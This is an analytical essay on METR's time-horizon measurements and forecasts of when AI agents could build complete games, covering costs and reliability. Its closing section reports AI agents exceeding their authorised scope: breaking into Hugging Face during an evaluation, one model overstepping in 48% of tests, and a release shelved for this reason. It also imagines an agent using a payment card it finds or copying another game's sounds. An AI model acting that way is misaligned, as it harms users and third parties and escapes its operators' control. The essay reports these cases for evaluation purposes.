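The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time. Only part of the work on a game can be split up this way. Different artists could draw 50 enemies in parallel, but somebody still has to make the enemies, levels and controls work together.

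### From 30 seconds to a working week

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates up to February 2026. The last row comes from METR's November update, which The Information reported and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relayed. That row presumably also uses the 50% standard.

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
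| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

Growth has sped up. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models with a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Tenfold annual growth means a doubling every 3.6 months, which is also Faisal's figure for November.

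The same post predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, because developers had been increasing the share of their computing power that goes to reinforcement learning, and that share can't keep growing quickly once it is large. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

The individual estimates are very uncertain. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and left few that were hard enough to show its limits. In March, METR (2026) noted that it had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and that the choice of tasks alone often made an estimate uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

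Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR had added much longer tasks, so it could measure a horizon of a week. However, Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. If METR's experts overestimate the times for long tasks by a factor of two, the measured horizon will also be twice as long as it should be. Such errors are likely, because METR's researcher could only say that each of the two card games would have taken 2 to 8 weeks.

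### Another year of doubling

If the horizon is H₀ today and doubles every d months, then after m months it is

H = H₀ × 2^(m/d)

If the horizon starts at one 40-hour working week and doubles every four months, it would reach two working weeks after four months, four after eight months and eight after a year. This projection depends heavily on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon in September 2027 |
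|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 10.1 times | 403 hours, or 10 weeks |
| 4 months | 8 times | 320 hours, or 8 weeks |
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 131 hours, or just over 3 weeks |

The formula would have worked for the past year. With a four-month doubling time, Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February becomes 12 × 2^(7/4) = 40 hours in September. METR found the same figure for Astra, although the tasks had changed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* made a similar extrapolation in June 2026, saying that if the trend holds, AI systems could be capable in 2027 of tasks that take a person weeks.

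Many small commercial games take a person weeks or months to make. Using the table to estimate when agents will be able to make them assumes that success half the time is good enough and that making a game is like the software tasks METR uses.

### Is success half the time enough?

One of METR's tasks is to write code that matches payments across time zones and currencies without processing any of them twice. The specification is 3,000 words long, and experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, praises the care that went into the tasks. But he objects to rating an AI system by its time horizon, the length of the tasks it gets right half the time. The best horizons were under two hours when he wrote this. They have grown a lot since then, but his objection still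 applies, because no company wants payment code that has an even chance of being wrong.

A 50% horizon is an average across tasks, and the chance of success varies widely from one task to another. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The agent always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again could therefore help with only about a third of the tasks, and someone whose game falls into the group that always fails could pay for ten attempts without getting a working game.

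METR also reports horizons at 80% success. Naam gives a figure of about four hours for Mythos Preview in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The 80% horizons grow at about the same rate as the 50% ones, so a stricter standard delays the forecast without changing the trend. But the delay can be long. With the example curve above (β = 1), an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would reach 99% success only on tasks of about 24 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, all of them very short.

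### Tasks with clear answers

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers, because the tasks are so unrealistic. He relies partly on METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work: a script can score every task, none involves other agents, and few penalize mistakes or require the agent to conserve a limited resource.

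Some of these differences matter little for a small offline game, because the agent works in its own folder, doesn't have to negotiate with anyone and can undo a bad edit. Automatic scoring matters much more, since a script can check that a boss loses health but not that the fight is exciting. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running a script.

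The median project in the Remote Labor Index took a professional 11.5 hours, slightly less than Opus 4.6's horizon. If the horizon applied to those projects, the model should have completed roughly half of them, but even the newer Opus 4.8 completed only 8.3%. Many of the projects involve design or 3D work instead of programming, but making a game also involves such work.

METR's November update included a few tasks that require judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems. METR's staff rated the designs and didn't consider any of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

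Two small and very different pieces of evidence suggest that models' judgment is improving. Faisal reports that METR rated Opus 5.5's work on the design task "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". Willison also credits Opus 5.5 with making fun games. Nobody can estimate a doubling time for judgment from so few tasks.

### What agents do inside OpenAI and Google

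OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often agents complete the tasks that its own researchers give them.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by type of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but 35% of those for launching one and 25% of those for writing code to serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of time to correct.

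Ramez Naam, an author and investor, uses these data to argue that METR's chart is badly misleading about real work. He estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests, unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark give horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations predict.

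OpenAI's own numbers can support either side, depending on the success rate one cares about. Suppose the tasks in the two bands take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints. Fitting METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's four percentages then gives these results:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| β | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

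The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, while the 80% horizon barely changed. On this reading, agents became much more likely to complete a long task but only slightly more reliable on short ones. The calculation is rough because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the table. It also leaves out Naam's adjustment, so the exact match with his 16 minutes is partly coincidence.

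Part of the gap between METR's chart and Naam's numbers comes from how human time is counted. METR times professionals who are new to each task, like a freelancer or a new employee. Naam notes that an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times faster. If the times at OpenAI reflect such experts, the 33-fold gap shrinks to about threefold. METR's method is arguably better for a new game, because a freelancer hired to make one also starts without context.

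Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Even a 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, which would take about 20 months at four months each. That would reassure forecasters who expect rapid progress if real-world horizons grew as fast as METR's, but Naam disputes that they do.

### Forecasts of faster and slower progress

Progress could speed up if AI systems help build their successors. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic studying this. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, METR estimated that by October the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

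Outsiders can't check that last figure properly because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration. The estimate covers only abilities that are easy to measure, so it doesn't show that models are getting better at game design twice as fast.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in 2025. According to Naam, in its fast version AI systems could complete coding tasks that take a person months by late 2026, and tasks that take more than a year by the end of 2027. METR's latest estimate is tasks that take about a week, so progress has been slower than that scenario even on METR's benchmark. The group has since revised its forecasts, and it moved its timelines earlier again after METR's report on Anthropic.

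Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks the latest revision goes in the right direction but too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a system that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at a little under 50%. If nobody slows development down, he would be surprised not to see something close to it by the end of 2028.

Other forecasters expect AI that can do most people's jobs to take much longer. In a survey from April and May 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. But the survey's definition requires a system to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. An agent could make excellent games long before it met that standard, so the forecast is compatible with rapid progress in game development. The institute also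 says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

### Forecasts about code and games

A bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, bears more directly on whether an agent can make a complete game. One of its tasks is to write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. Length is no longer the obstacle, since GLM-5.3's median game in 3D GameDev Arena had almost 14,000 lines and Carlini's agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler.

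The "bug-free" requirement is much harder to meet. Bun's Rust version passed a suite of more than a million checks and still had at least 19 faults. Few commercial games would meet the requirement either, so an agent could make a game that people pay for and still fail this item. The result would also depend on how hard the judges looked for bugs.

Elon Musk promised more directly that his company xAI would release an AI-generated game by the end of 2026. A release wouldn't necessarily show that an agent can make a game by itself, because "AI-generated" could describe *Saltline*, which came from a single prompt, or *Sumiro*, whose maker directed the work throughout. Readers would need to know what xAI's employees did before treating the game as evidence.

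### What long runs cost

An agent that can finish a project may still cost too much to be worth using. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, 62% more than in September, and a tenth of the researchers used at least $23,000 worth a day. OpenAI runs its own models, so its costs are probably lower, but an outside customer would pay the list price.

METR has proposed measuring an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and a person achieve the same amount of improvement. The budget includes the cost of computing power. A person is better value than the agent only above that budget.

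The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first test, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contributors needed about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run and estimated expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise.

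The contest had already been through dozens of improvements, so the easy ones were gone. In a new game, almost everything an agent adds at first is an improvement. An agent may therefore cost much less than a person for the first version but more for the final polish. This would be difficult to test, because a game has no single measure, like training time, of how much it has improved.

The comparison also depends on whose work the agent replaces. The run that produced *Saltline* cost about $550. That would pay for less than four hours of work at METR's rate of $150 an hour, but about 25 hours at the average rate of about $22 an hour for freelancers in the Remote Labor Index. Failed runs would add to the cost of each finished game.

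### Permission to act

An agent that makes a game from start to finish may need to install programs, download art, pay for a 3D model and upload the finished game to a store. Each of these requires access that the agent could misuse. The risk is greatest when the agent gets stuck. For example, if a sound pack costs money, the agent might use a payment card it finds on the machine or copy the sounds from another game.

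OpenAI tests whether models stay within their authorised limits when a task is difficult or impossible. It designed the test after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards that customers' versions have, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved its planned public release because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Those tests may have been stricter than the earlier one, but the case shows that a newer, more capable model isn't necessarily safer to run unsupervised. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*.

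Users can limit the damage by running the agent on a separate machine that holds no passwords or payment details. The agent then can't buy the sound pack or publish the game, so a person has to do both.
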